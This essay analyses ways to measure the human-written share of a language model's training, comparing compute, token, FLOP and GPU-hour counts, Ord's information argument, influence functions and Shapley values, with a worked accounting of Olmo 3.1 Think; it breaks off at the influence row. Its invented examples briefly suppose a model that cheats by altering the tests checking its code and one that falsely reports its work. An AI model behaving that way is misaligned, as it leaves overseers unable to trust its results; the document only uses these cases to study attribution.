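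The widest possible boundary would include all of a developer's research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Trial runs, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data took most of the rest. Trial runs help a developer decide how to train a model, but they don't adjust the weights of the model it releases. Including them would make the human share a measure of how a company spends its research budget.

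The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose AI models give one explicit rule for counting compute. They interpret the EU's AI Act, under which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's total covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On that principle, the total includes the compute used to generate rollouts as well as the compute used for updates. Under a separate test in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the obligations of a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. These rules are for identifying powerful models and the companies responsible for them, so they don't require anyone to record who wrote the training text.

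Labels can mislead even when the boundary is clear. 机器之心 describes Kaplan's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. If they did, the figure for "RL compute" would include compute used to learn from human text. The human share formula avoids this problem if the developer records the author of each text, not just the stage in which the model trained on it.

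### Reported shares for RL

Few developers say how they divide compute between pretraining and RL. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all companies were spending little on the RL stage but were working quickly to scale it up. OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, and Epoch AI concluded that this figure almost certainly referred to RL alone. Epoch expected that, with growth like this, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold per year.

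The available figures, as a percentage of the compute used for the base model, are:

| Model | Date of figure | Later training relative to base model | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | about 20% | RL, outside estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | under 1% | RL, outside estimate |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | under 0.01% | RL, outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | RL, from the developer's chart |
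| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | all post-training, from the developer |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | continued pretraining and RL, from the developer's chart |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI. For Phi-4-reasoning, it assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives 460 million tokens over the whole RL stage. At 6N FLOP per token, a model with 14 billion parameters would use about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the attempts would raise the figure to 5 × 10^19 FLOP, still a negligible part of the total. The low percentages for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are weak evidence of how much RL a reasoning model needs, because both had first learned from models that had already undergone RL.

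Grok 4's figure comes from a chart that its developer, xAI, showed at the launch, which puts RL at about the same level as pretraining. If the chart measures FLOP, the human share of the two stages combined can be at most about 50%, even if people wrote every word of the pretraining text. If it measures GPU-hours, and RL's utilization was half that of pretraining, RL used a third of the combined FLOP and the limit rises to about 67%.

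Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic in which about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own further training and RL. The remaining 15% would be the training of Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's part was about 5.7 times as large, far beyond the European Commission's threshold of one third. The 85% is the highest figure in the table, but it doesn't put a useful limit on the human share. That share is at most about 15% if nearly all of Cursor's part was RL, but it could be much higher if a large part was continued pretraining on code that people wrote.

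The table doesn't show a steady rise. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is a minimum and covers all of post-training, while the one for R1 is an outside estimate of RL alone, so we can't tell from them whether the company increased or reduced RL's share. The developers also had different aims. Cursor was specializing an existing general model for programming, which leaves more of the total for later training than building a general model from scratch.

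Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP in total to train, and many took considerably less. It did not break down the totals. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

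A total below 10^26 is compatible with any human share, since RL could account for 1% of it or 90%. If Anthropic also published a model's active parameters and number of pretraining tokens, an outsider could multiply their product by six to get the pretraining compute, then subtract that from an exact total to get the rest. The human share would still depend on who wrote the pretraining text. The total may also include an unknown amount of compute for generating synthetic data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it. But he argues that the total for a single run has become a much worse guide to a model's capabilities than pretraining loss, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress.

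### How much a model can learn from each FLOP

Counting compute assumes that a FLOP spent on RL matters as much as one spent on pretraining. But in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL on long tasks gives a model about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. If he is right, and information is what matters, then a compute count greatly overstates RL's share and understates the human share.

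Ord's calculation starts with pretraining. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits of information from each token (the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size). Some tokens are far more common than others, and once a model has learned their frequencies, it can learn only about 11 bits from each. The preceding text makes the next token more predictable still, and he estimates that the model receives about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

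Ord checks this estimate against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters and to have been trained on about 10^13 tokens. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, the model can store 3 × 10^13 bits, or 3 bits per training token. Ord is surprised by how close the match is. It shows that the estimate is at least possible, but doesn't prove that the model learned 3 bits from each token.

In RL with a pass-or-fail test, the model learns at most one bit from a whole rollout. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. When success has probability p, the average information is:

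**−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

This comes to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, because a nearly predictable result carries little information. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for long reasoning at that time, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. That is 30,000 times less than in pretraining.

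Longer tasks widen the gap. The research organization METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens, input and output combined, for each task in a set of software and research problems. Ord guesses that a task at the limit of the model's abilities takes about a million output tokens. One bit per million tokens in RL is 3 million times less than 3 bits per token in pretraining. He assumes that both kinds of training use the same compute per token. At 8N FLOPs per token for RL and 6N for pretraining, the ratio per FLOP is about 4 million, so the difference hardly affects his conclusion.

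Weighting by information would make the human share of DeepSeek-R1's whole training run almost exactly the human share of its pretraining. Its 2 trillion RL tokens, at 10,000 tokens per rollout, are 200 million rollouts, which provide at most 200 million bits. Its base model was pretrained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. RL accounts for 17% of the FLOP in the two stages but at most about 0.0005% of the information.

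Ord's figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less than the ceiling in either kind of training. He also points out that some information is more valuable than other information. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. At 3 bits per token, a 100-token comment provides about 300 bits, most of them about its wording, while a test of whether a program works provides one. Weighting training by information would give the comment 300 times the weight of the test. The best reply to the argument as an objection to counting compute is therefore that bits have the same flaw as tokens. They measure how much there is to learn from a text, regardless of whether it affects anything people care about.

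Richer feedback can also raise the limit on how much information the model receives. A developer could score partial success, and a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Cursor takes a different approach for rollouts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and goes on to finish the task, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for each next token. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

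The model gets a detailed target for every token in that part of the rollout, so the limit of one bit per rollout no longer applies. But the targets come from the same model, which could already respond to the hint, so the only new information is in the hint and the choice of where to put it. Cursor uses the method alongside ordinary rewards for whole rollouts, to which Ord's calculation still applies.

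Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to a related argument by Ord, about the returns to RL rather than the information in it. In OpenAI's two charts of o1's scores on AIME, 100 times as much compute for answering the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few data points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. It adds that RL methods have probably become much more efficient since. In one comparison, at much lower levels of compute, the same multiplication of compute produced more than twice as much improvement with a newer method as with an older one.

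None of this refutes the calculation in bits, but it weakens the inference that little information means little effect. It also creates a problem for compute counts. If better methods get more out of the same number of operations, then using 20% of compute for RL may have quite different effects on the finished model in 2024 and in 2026.

The results for o1 suggest that compute can even understate RL's importance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and finds far better results on difficult science and mathematics questions with little more training compute. A stage with a small share of the FLOP therefore produced a large improvement. Ord explains such successes by saying that RL teaches narrowly. In his view, RL can take a model very far on the tasks a developer chooses, while pretraining also improves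 it on thousands of subjects that nobody targeted, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. If so, the same RL stage could deserve more weight than its share of compute for a mathematics score and almost none for knowledge of Chinese history.

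## The case for counting influence on behavior

If one stage of training can matter a great deal for mathematics and hardly at all for Chinese history, no fixed weight per token or per operation will suit both. Most people who ask about the human share want to know how the finished model will act, so data should count according to how much it influences the model's behavior. A small dataset that changed how the model treats its users would then get far more weight than a large one that a developer could delete without any effect.

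The size of a source can be a poor guide to its effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied about 393,000 examples that crowdworkers had produced to teach a model whether one sentence follows from another. A worker's influence on the model was unrelated to the number of examples the worker had contributed. In a second task, where simple rules labeled text about chemicals and diseases, rules that labeled more examples did have more influence. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, estimated the value of patient records from 22 British health centers for predicting cancer. For colon cancer, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value, meaning that on average they made the predictions worse, but a count of records would have given them the same credit as any others.

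Reading the data isn't enough to judge its influence either. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic examples for fine-tuning and found that examples with very similar meanings, as measured by a language model's internal representations, could differ substantially in their estimated influence on the model.

Influence can also cover human work that the model never receives as input, such as the tests that score its rollouts. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, treat services such as checking a dataset's labels as separate contributors alongside the datasets.

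### Training with and without the data

The influence of a group of data, G, on a behavior, B, is a difference between two models:

**influence of G = B(model trained on all the data) − B(model trained on all the data except G)**

B can be anything measurable, such as a test score or how often a model gives false reports of its own work. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) uses the model's loss on a reference set of 128 examples that represent a skill. Lower loss is better, so useful data has a negative influence on the loss.

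The definition leaves open how to train the model on the remaining text. Suppose a developer removes the 5 trillion model-written tokens from a corpus of 10 trillion. One pass over the remainder makes the run half as long, so any drop in ability partly reflects less training. Two passes would restore the length but repeat every document. Adding 5 trillion new human tokens would avoid both problems, but the result would then show how model-written text compares with more human text, rather than what it adds. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) used this kind of swap in a small experiment, fine-tuning models on matched sets of passages that differed in one feature of the writing.

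Chance also affects the comparison. The starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes between how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different and how one specific model would have behaved. Estimating the average requires several runs. To find out how the specific model would have behaved, the developer has to repeat the original run with the same random choices and change only the data.

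### The influence-function formula

Retraining a large model for every group of data would be very expensive, so researchers look for ways to estimate the result. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics. They calculate how the trained model would shift if one training example counted very slightly more, then extrapolate to removing the example. For a training example z and a test example z′, the estimated rise in the test loss from removing z is:

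**(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)**

Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the loss, the penalty for poor predictions. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. The other terms are:

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the model's weights. If the model already predicts the example almost perfectly, the pull is close to zero, and so is the influence.
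- **H** is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated shift large in directions where moving the weights would do little harm to predictions on the rest of the data.
- **∇L(z′)** is the gradient of the loss on the test example. It converts the shift in the weights into a change in the behavior of interest.

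A positive result means that z helped, because removing it would make the test prediction worse. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can change the sign of the result. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training 7s made it harder for the model to recognize a particular test 7. Without H⁻¹, the formula wrongly rated every training 7 as helpful.

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction like a bowl, and smooth enough to have second derivatives. Language models don't meet these conditions, since their loss has a far more complicated shape and developers stop training before it reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang still got useful estimates for small image-recognition networks. Size is also an obstacle, since the Hessian for a model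 with 14 billion parameters, like Phi-4, would have about 2 × 10^20 entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by calculating only its product with one column of numbers at a time.

The extrapolation is a further assumption, and it is important for the human share. Suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower the weight by 0.75, to 2.25, but the average of the other three numbers is 2. With a million numbers, the error from removing one would be negligible. But if the developer removes half of the numbers, the formula predicts only half of the true change, however many numbers there are. Koh and colleagues found that the formula usually underestimates the effect of large groups on real datasets too. Human-written text is such a large group, since it is often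 about half of a language model's training data.

### Other ways to estimate influence

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that measures influence as training happens rather than by estimating what would have happened without some of the data. It follows the loss on a test example and credits each change to the data used at that step. If an update on an encyclopedia page lowers the test loss from 2.50 to 2.48, the page gets a credit of 0.02. When each update uses a single example, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss. Following every step is impractical, so the usual version estimates the credits by multiplying the training and test gradients at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, says this shortcut may make the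 estimates less accurate.

TracIn seems to provide the weights that the human share formula needs, one for each document and adding up to a fixed total. These weights depend on the order of training. If a model trains on a human-written page and a paraphrase of it, whichever comes first gets most of the credit for a fact they share. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the method takes the training set as given, so its scores describe one training run and don't directly predict what a different dataset would have produced.

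Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated influence by training 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the same 50,000 photographs. For a given test picture, they recorded how strongly each classifier favored the correct label, then used linear regression to estimate how much each photograph contributed to that result. The same classifiers can be reused for any number of test pictures, so studying more pictures takes little extra compute. Each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, but for a language model whose full training run takes 10^24 FLOP, 300,000 half-length runs would cost about $250 billion, even at the low end of Denain and Wu's cost range. Dividing the data into a few large groups would make the method far cheaper, but it would no longer measure the influence of individual documents.

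Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, gives every training example a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would mean leaving the example out. It then works backward from the finished model through the whole training run, one update at a time, to calculate how a chosen measurement would respond to a small change in each weight. This gives the influence function exactly, without assuming that training reached a minimum. MAGIC predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly when the researchers removed a random 1% of it, and less accurately for larger removals.

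MAGIC's calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and has to be repeated for every behavior. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed by measuring combinations of behaviors in a single backward pass and estimating the individual results from those. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters. MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could achieve this by training for a few hundred updates first and treating the result as the starting point. But the method then ignores the data from those first updates, and in a language model most of that data could be human text.

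### Why there is no single human share of influence

Even perfect measurements of influence would not produce a unique human share. Consider an invented model that learns from human text and then from its own rollouts in RL. The rollouts are useless for teaching a model language from scratch. A developer tests all four combinations of data on a programming task, and also measures how often the model cheats by altering the tests that check its code:

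| Training data | Task score | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Human text only | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Model-generated data only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Removing the human text lowers the task score from 0.9 to 0, a loss of 100%. Removing the model-generated data lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, a loss of 33%. The losses add up to 133% because both include the part of the score that requires both kinds of data.

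Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how much of a disease is due to each of its causes. According to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the separate shares for ischemic heart disease add up to almost 270%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives a total of 115.8% for five causes of death from esophageal cancer. The second paper solves this by reporting the effects of combinations separately. The five causes acting alone then account for 41.9% of deaths, their combinations for about 33%, and other factors for the rest. In the invented example, human text alone would account for 67% of the task score, model-generated data alone for none of it, and the combination for 33%. This description is accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the 33% is human.

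The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does divide the joint part. It imagines adding the contributors one at a time, records how much each one adds, and averages over every possible order. Ghorbani and Zou apply it to training data and show that, up to a constant, it is the only rule that meets three conditions. Data that never changes the result gets nothing, and two datasets that always make the same difference get the same amount. If the result is the sum of two scores, each dataset's value is the sum of its values for those scores. For two groups, with V as the score and H and M as the human and model-generated data, the human value is:

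**½ × [V(H) − V(no data)] + ½ × [V(H and M) − V(M)]**

Human text raises the task score from 0 to 0.6 if it comes first and from 0 to 0.9 if it comes second. Its average gain is 0.75, or 83% of the final 0.9. The model-generated data adds nothing if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its average gain is 0.15, or 17%.

The same Shapley calculation gives quite different shares for cheating. Human text adds 0.05 to the cheating rate if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.275, or 55% of the final rate. The model-generated data gets the other 0.225, or 45%, although removing it would eliminate 90% of the cheating.

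Zheng and colleagues object to averaging over orders that could never occur. Half of the Shapley calculation imagines RL on a model that has not yet learned any language. They propose fixing the order of the stages and averaging only among contributors to the same stage. With human text first, each kind of data gets exactly what it added when it arrived. The three rules give these shares:

| Rule | Task score, human / model | Cheating, human / model |
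|---|---|---|
| Remove one group and keep the other | 100% / 33% | 100% / 90% |
| Shapley value | 83% / 17% | 55% / 45% |
| Fixed order, human text first | 67% / 33% | 10% / 90% |

For cheating, the same four measurements can give a human share of 10%, 55% or 100%, depending on how credit is assigned for the part that needs both kinds of data. None of these figures is a mistake. Fixing the order of the stages gives all the credit for this joint part to the later stage, while the Shapley value splits it equally. The choice matters most when the joint part is large, as it is for behaviors that appear only after RL.

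Zheng and colleagues also show that the ordinary Shapley value rewards copying. If someone adds an exact copy of every document, the copies get half the total value, even if they teach the model nothing new. A developer could therefore push the human share toward 50% by adding close paraphrases of its entire human corpus. With a fixed order that puts the originals first, paraphrases get credit only for what they add. But pretraining usually mixes originals and paraphrases, so this order would reflect where the text came from rather than when the model saw it.

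A fixed order can produce shares above 100% or below zero when later training suppresses a behavior. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time after learning from human text, and safety training on model-generated examples reduces this to 5%. As a percentage of the final rate, the human share is 400% and the model-generated share is −300%. Reporting the drop from 20% to 5% is clearer.

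A single human share for everything a model does would depend on how much someone thinks each behavior matters. If the programming score and the cheating rate count equally, the Shapley share of human text for the two together is 73%. If cheating counts ten times as much, the share falls to 59%.

These difficulties also arise in real training. Jiao and Xiong built groups of synthetic examples, ranging from a single topic to a mixture of 20, whose average individual influence was almost the same. The influence of each group as a whole varied far more widely. They then trained a 400-million-parameter model on the groups that each measure rated best. Choosing by group influence improved the model's results on tasks that required writing an answer by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% for individual influence. The two measures gave similar results on multiple-choice tests.

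In an RL experiment with groups of 128 examples, choosing examples by their individual influence gave an average score of 33.5, worse than the 34.2 from choosing at random. Choosing by group influence gave 35.2. Adding up estimates for individual documents is therefore not a reliable way to measure the influence of human text as a whole, but both the influence-function formula and MAGIC estimate a group's influence this way.

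### Whether pretraining makes every behavior human

A skeptic could say that influence gives a trivial answer, because everything a model does depends on pretraining. A model that can't read a request can't carry it out. If people wrote the pretraining text, removing it eliminates every behavior, so the human share measured by removal is always 100%. In the invented example, it was 100% for both the programming score and the cheating. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that leaving out whole datasets overestimates the influence of the large ones.

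Rollouts can't replace pretraining, but several trillion tokens of rephrased web pages might. Some small models have learned language from synthetic text alone. A skeptic can respond that the models that wrote this synthetic text learned from people, but the human share depends only on who wrote the words.

A better reply is to ask what changes at the margin. Developers decide whether to run RL for longer, drop a dataset or replace one set of tasks with another, rather than whether to train on language at all. They need to know how the model's behavior would respond to such changes. Suppose that halving the rollouts in the invented example would reduce cheating from 50% to 20%, while halving the human text would reduce it only to 48%. Changing the rollouts would then be the more promising remedy, even though the model couldn't cheat without pretraining. Influence functions suit this question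 because they measure the effect of small changes to the actual training data. Their errors on large removals matter much less here.

A developer can also find out when a behavior appeared, without retraining, by testing the checkpoints it saved between stages. If a model cheats 5% of the time before RL and 50% after, most of the behavior appeared during RL. This doesn't show whether the influence was human, since the RL stage may include human-written tasks and tests.

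Marginal effects are also biased, because they undervalue plentiful data. Removing 1% of the web pages may change almost nothing, since the other 99% contain the same grammar and most of the same facts. Multiplying that small effect by 100 would wrongly suggest that the model hardly needed the web.

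## One training run counted in several ways

Applying each count to the same training run shows how much the counts differ, and how much reinforcement learning it takes before some put the human share above half and others put it below.

### A stylized run

This example uses an invented run with round numbers. A model pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, of which people wrote 70% and other models 30%, in batches of 16 million tokens. In RL, it then generates 1 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on each token once, in batches of 50 million. The chips reach 25% of their peak speed in pretraining and 12.5% in RL, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges.

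In the table below, the human share is the first column of numbers divided by the sum of the next two. FLOP are in trillions per active parameter. GPU-hours are in the same units, but the RL figure is doubled because the chips run at half the speed during RL.

| Count | Human text | All pretraining | Rollouts | Human share | Share with ten times the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | 437,500 | 625,000 | 20,000 | 68% | 53% |
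| Tokens (trillions) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 64% | 35% |
| FLOP | 42 | 60 | 8 | 62% | 30% |
| GPU-hours (relative) | 42 | 60 | 16 | 55% | 19% |

Human text makes up the majority by every count when the run includes 1 trillion tokens of rollouts. With 10 trillion, it is the majority only by gradient updates, where its share is 437,500 / (625,000 + 200,000), or about 53%. Its share of GPU-hours is then 42 / (60 + 160), or about 19%.

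The human share falls below half at 1.5 trillion tokens of rollouts if measured by GPU-hours, 3 trillion by FLOP, 4 trillion by tokens, and 12.5 trillion by updates. A developer who stopped at 2 trillion could correctly report that the run was 66% human by updates or 46% human by GPU-hours.

The share by updates is high entirely because of the batch sizes, since an RL update in this run covers about three times as many tokens as a pretraining update. The shares by FLOP and by GPU-hours differ because utilization is lower in RL. The shares by tokens and by FLOP don't depend on batch size or utilization, and they differ by only two to five percentage points.

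### A fully documented run

Few developers publish enough to repeat this exercise for a real model, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, batch sizes and computing time for each stage of a family of open models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents a newer family from November 2026, but those are base models, so they have no RL stage.

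The example here is Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ai2 first released Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Because the two versions differ only in the amount of RL, comparing them shows how additional RL affects each count.

**Pretraining** used 5.5 trillion tokens. In Ai2's mixture, 76% of the tokens come from ordinary web pages and 14% from academic PDFs. Most of the rest come from code and mathematical web pages. Ai2 added no synthetic data at this stage. It used a model to transcribe the PDFs, but the model didn't write their content.

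**Midtraining** used 100 billion tokens from 24 sources. Ai2 labels 20 of them as synthetic, including one for which GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Those 20 sources supply 57.5 billion tokens, which leaves a human share of 42%. But they include Flan, a 5-billion-token collection of older benchmark questions put into templates. If people wrote those questions, the human share could be as high as 47%.

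Ai2 ran midtraining twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the weights of the two resulting models. Both runs affected the finished model, so the count below includes both, as Ettinger and colleagues do in their running total. It treats fine-tuning the same way, because Ai2 merged two models there too. Counting each merged run as half a run would be equally defensible and would raise the human shares by one to three percentage points.

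**Long-document training** prepared the model for texts of up to 65,536 tokens. Two-thirds of its 100 billion tokens came from the midtraining mixture and 18% from unaltered PDFs. The other 16% came from PDFs to which an earlier Olmo model had added exercises, such as questions about how often a word occurs. The human share of this stage is 46% if Flan and the PDFs with added exercises count as model-written, and 65% if they count as human. Ettinger and colleagues list a running total of 6.2 trillion tokens after this stage, but the stages they describe add up to 5.8 trillion, the figure used here.

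**Supervised fine-tuning** used about 2.25 million prompts. People wrote some of them, but models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers.

**Preference tuning** then trained the model on 200,000 pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A large Qwen 3 model wrote the better answers and a very small one wrote the worse ones.

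**RL** used 128 prompts per update, with eight attempts at each. At an average of 14,628 tokens each, the 1,024 attempts total about 15 million tokens, nearly twice as many as in a pretraining update.

The table shows the full account for Olmo 3.1 Think. A dagger marks every figure that rests on an assumption.

| Stage | Tokens (billions) | Human share, at most | Gradient updates | GPU-hours (thousands) |
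|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5,500 | 100% † | 656,000 | 977 |
| Midtraining, two runs | 200 | 47% † | 48,000 | 37 |
| Long documents | 100 | 65% † | 11,921 | 25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two runs | 90 † | 0% † | 22,000 † | 18 † |
| Preference tuning | 3 † | 0% † | 1,563 | 1 † |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 † | 0% | 2,300 | 140 |

The assumptions are:

- **Human shares.** People wrote all of the pretraining text. Flan and the PDFs with inserted exercises count as human. The model did not learn to predict the prompts in fine-tuning and preference tuning, so only the answers count.
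- **Fine-tuning tokens.** Ettinger and colleagues give a total of 45.2 billion tokens and say that the model trained on the data twice. The table assumes that the total already includes both passes.
- **Preference-tuning tokens.** Every answer had the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, so the true figure is lower.
- **RL tokens.** Ettinger and colleagues report the average of 14,628 tokens for Olmo 3 in general. The table assumes that it held throughout this run.
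- **GPU-hours.** Ai2 tried four learning rates in fine-tuning, on 256 chips each, and merged two of the results. The table includes two of the four runs at the full 36 hours. For preference tuning, it assumes one job on 64 chips for 18 hours.

In most rows, the number of updates is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. For long-document training, this gives 11,921, which matches the number of the final step in Ai2's account.

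### Where the counts agree and disagree

Adding up the stages gives the human share for both versions of the model. The last column shows how many times more RL Olmo 3.1 Think would need for the share to fall to 50%, if nothing else changed.

| Count | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Increase in RL needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | 93% | 93% | about 280 times |
| Tokens | 96% | 95% | about 160 times |
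| FLOP | 96% | 95% | about 120 times |
| GPU-hours | 93% | 84% | about 7 times |

On these assumptions, Olmo 3.1 Think's training is mostly human by every count. The rollouts make up 0.6% of its training tokens, compared with 9% in the stylized run. Ai2 stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, and the model was still improving. The launch chart for Grok 4 suggests that companies with more compute have done much more of this training. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the human share of a frontier model.

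Counting gradient updates gave the highest human share in the stylized run, but here it gives a lower share than counting tokens. Midtraining and fine-tuning used batches half the size of those in pretraining, so they produced twice as many updates for the same amount of text, and much of that text was synthetic. The RL batches are again larger than the pretraining batches, but RL contributes too few updates to matter. Counting updates can therefore raise or lower the human share, depending on which stages have small batches.

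Extending RL from 750 to 2,300 steps hardly changed the first three shares, but it lowered the share measured by GPU-hours by nine percentage points. RL took 12% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1 Think but less than 1% of the FLOP. The whole RL stage used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 8 operations per parameter for each rollout token. Ai2 ran it on 224 H100 chips for about 26 days, which implies a utilization of just under 2%, compared with about 30% for pretraining by the same calculation.

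The true figure for RL is somewhat higher, because the chips also generated rollouts that Ai2 discarded when all eight attempts at a prompt got the same score. The estimate includes at least a day lost to technical problems. Even so, the estimate is below Denain and Wu's main range of 5% to 20% and near the bottom of the lower range in their appendix.

Generating the rollouts was the bottleneck. Of the 28 machines in the RL run, 20 only generated text, and the eight that updated the model spent 75% of their time waiting for that text. In a two-hour benchmark on older chips, Ettinger and colleagues found that the generating machine used only 1% of its arithmetic capacity but 43% of its memory bandwidth. They had already made generation more than three times as fast as it was in the software for their previous model.

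In the stylized run, chips were two times less efficient in RL than in pretraining, and the human share by GPU-hours was 55%. If they had been 17 times less efficient, as Ai2's appear to have been, the share would have been 21%. Human text would then have been a small minority by that count even with 1 trillion tokens of rollouts.

Measured by cost, the human share is 82% for Olmo 3 Think and 76% for Olmo 3.1 Think. Ai2's estimate of $2.75 million for Olmo 3 Think counts $2 per hour for each of the 1,024 chips in its cluster over 56 days, whether or not they were busy. The human share is lower by cost than by GPU-hours mainly because post-training occupied the cluster for nine days but used only some of the chips.

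### How much of the web text is human

The weakest assumption in the account is that people wrote all of the pretraining text. Ai2's web pages date from 2013 to the end of 2024, so those from the last two years came after the release of ChatGPT. The published breakdown of the corpus doesn't list model-written pages separately.

If models wrote 10% of the ordinary web pages, by tokens, the human share of Olmo 3.1 Think's training would fall from 95% to 88%. The AI-written pages would contain about 420 billion tokens, 12 times as many as all of the rollouts. For this model, the human share of tokens therefore depends far more on who wrote the web pages than on the amount of RL. The human share would fall to half only if models had written about 64% of the web pages.

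Ai2's method of selecting pages could have increased the amount of AI-written text. Ai2 scored pages with a trained classifier and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text included human answers from a Reddit forum and large collections of chatbot conversations, so it may have given high scores to web pages that chatbots wrote. If it did, those pages would make up a larger share of the tokens seen in training than of the pages Ai2 collected. Ettinger and colleagues don't report a test of this, and the effect could be small.

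The other assumptions change the human share less. If the 45.2 billion fine-tuning tokens cover only one of the two passes, the share falls from 95% to 94% by tokens and from 93% to 90% by updates. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the share by tokens would fall by less than one percentage point.

### The influence row

The tables have no row for influence because nobody has measured how Olmo 3.1 Think would behave without its human-written text. What Ettinger and colleagues do publish is the model's scores after each part of post-training:

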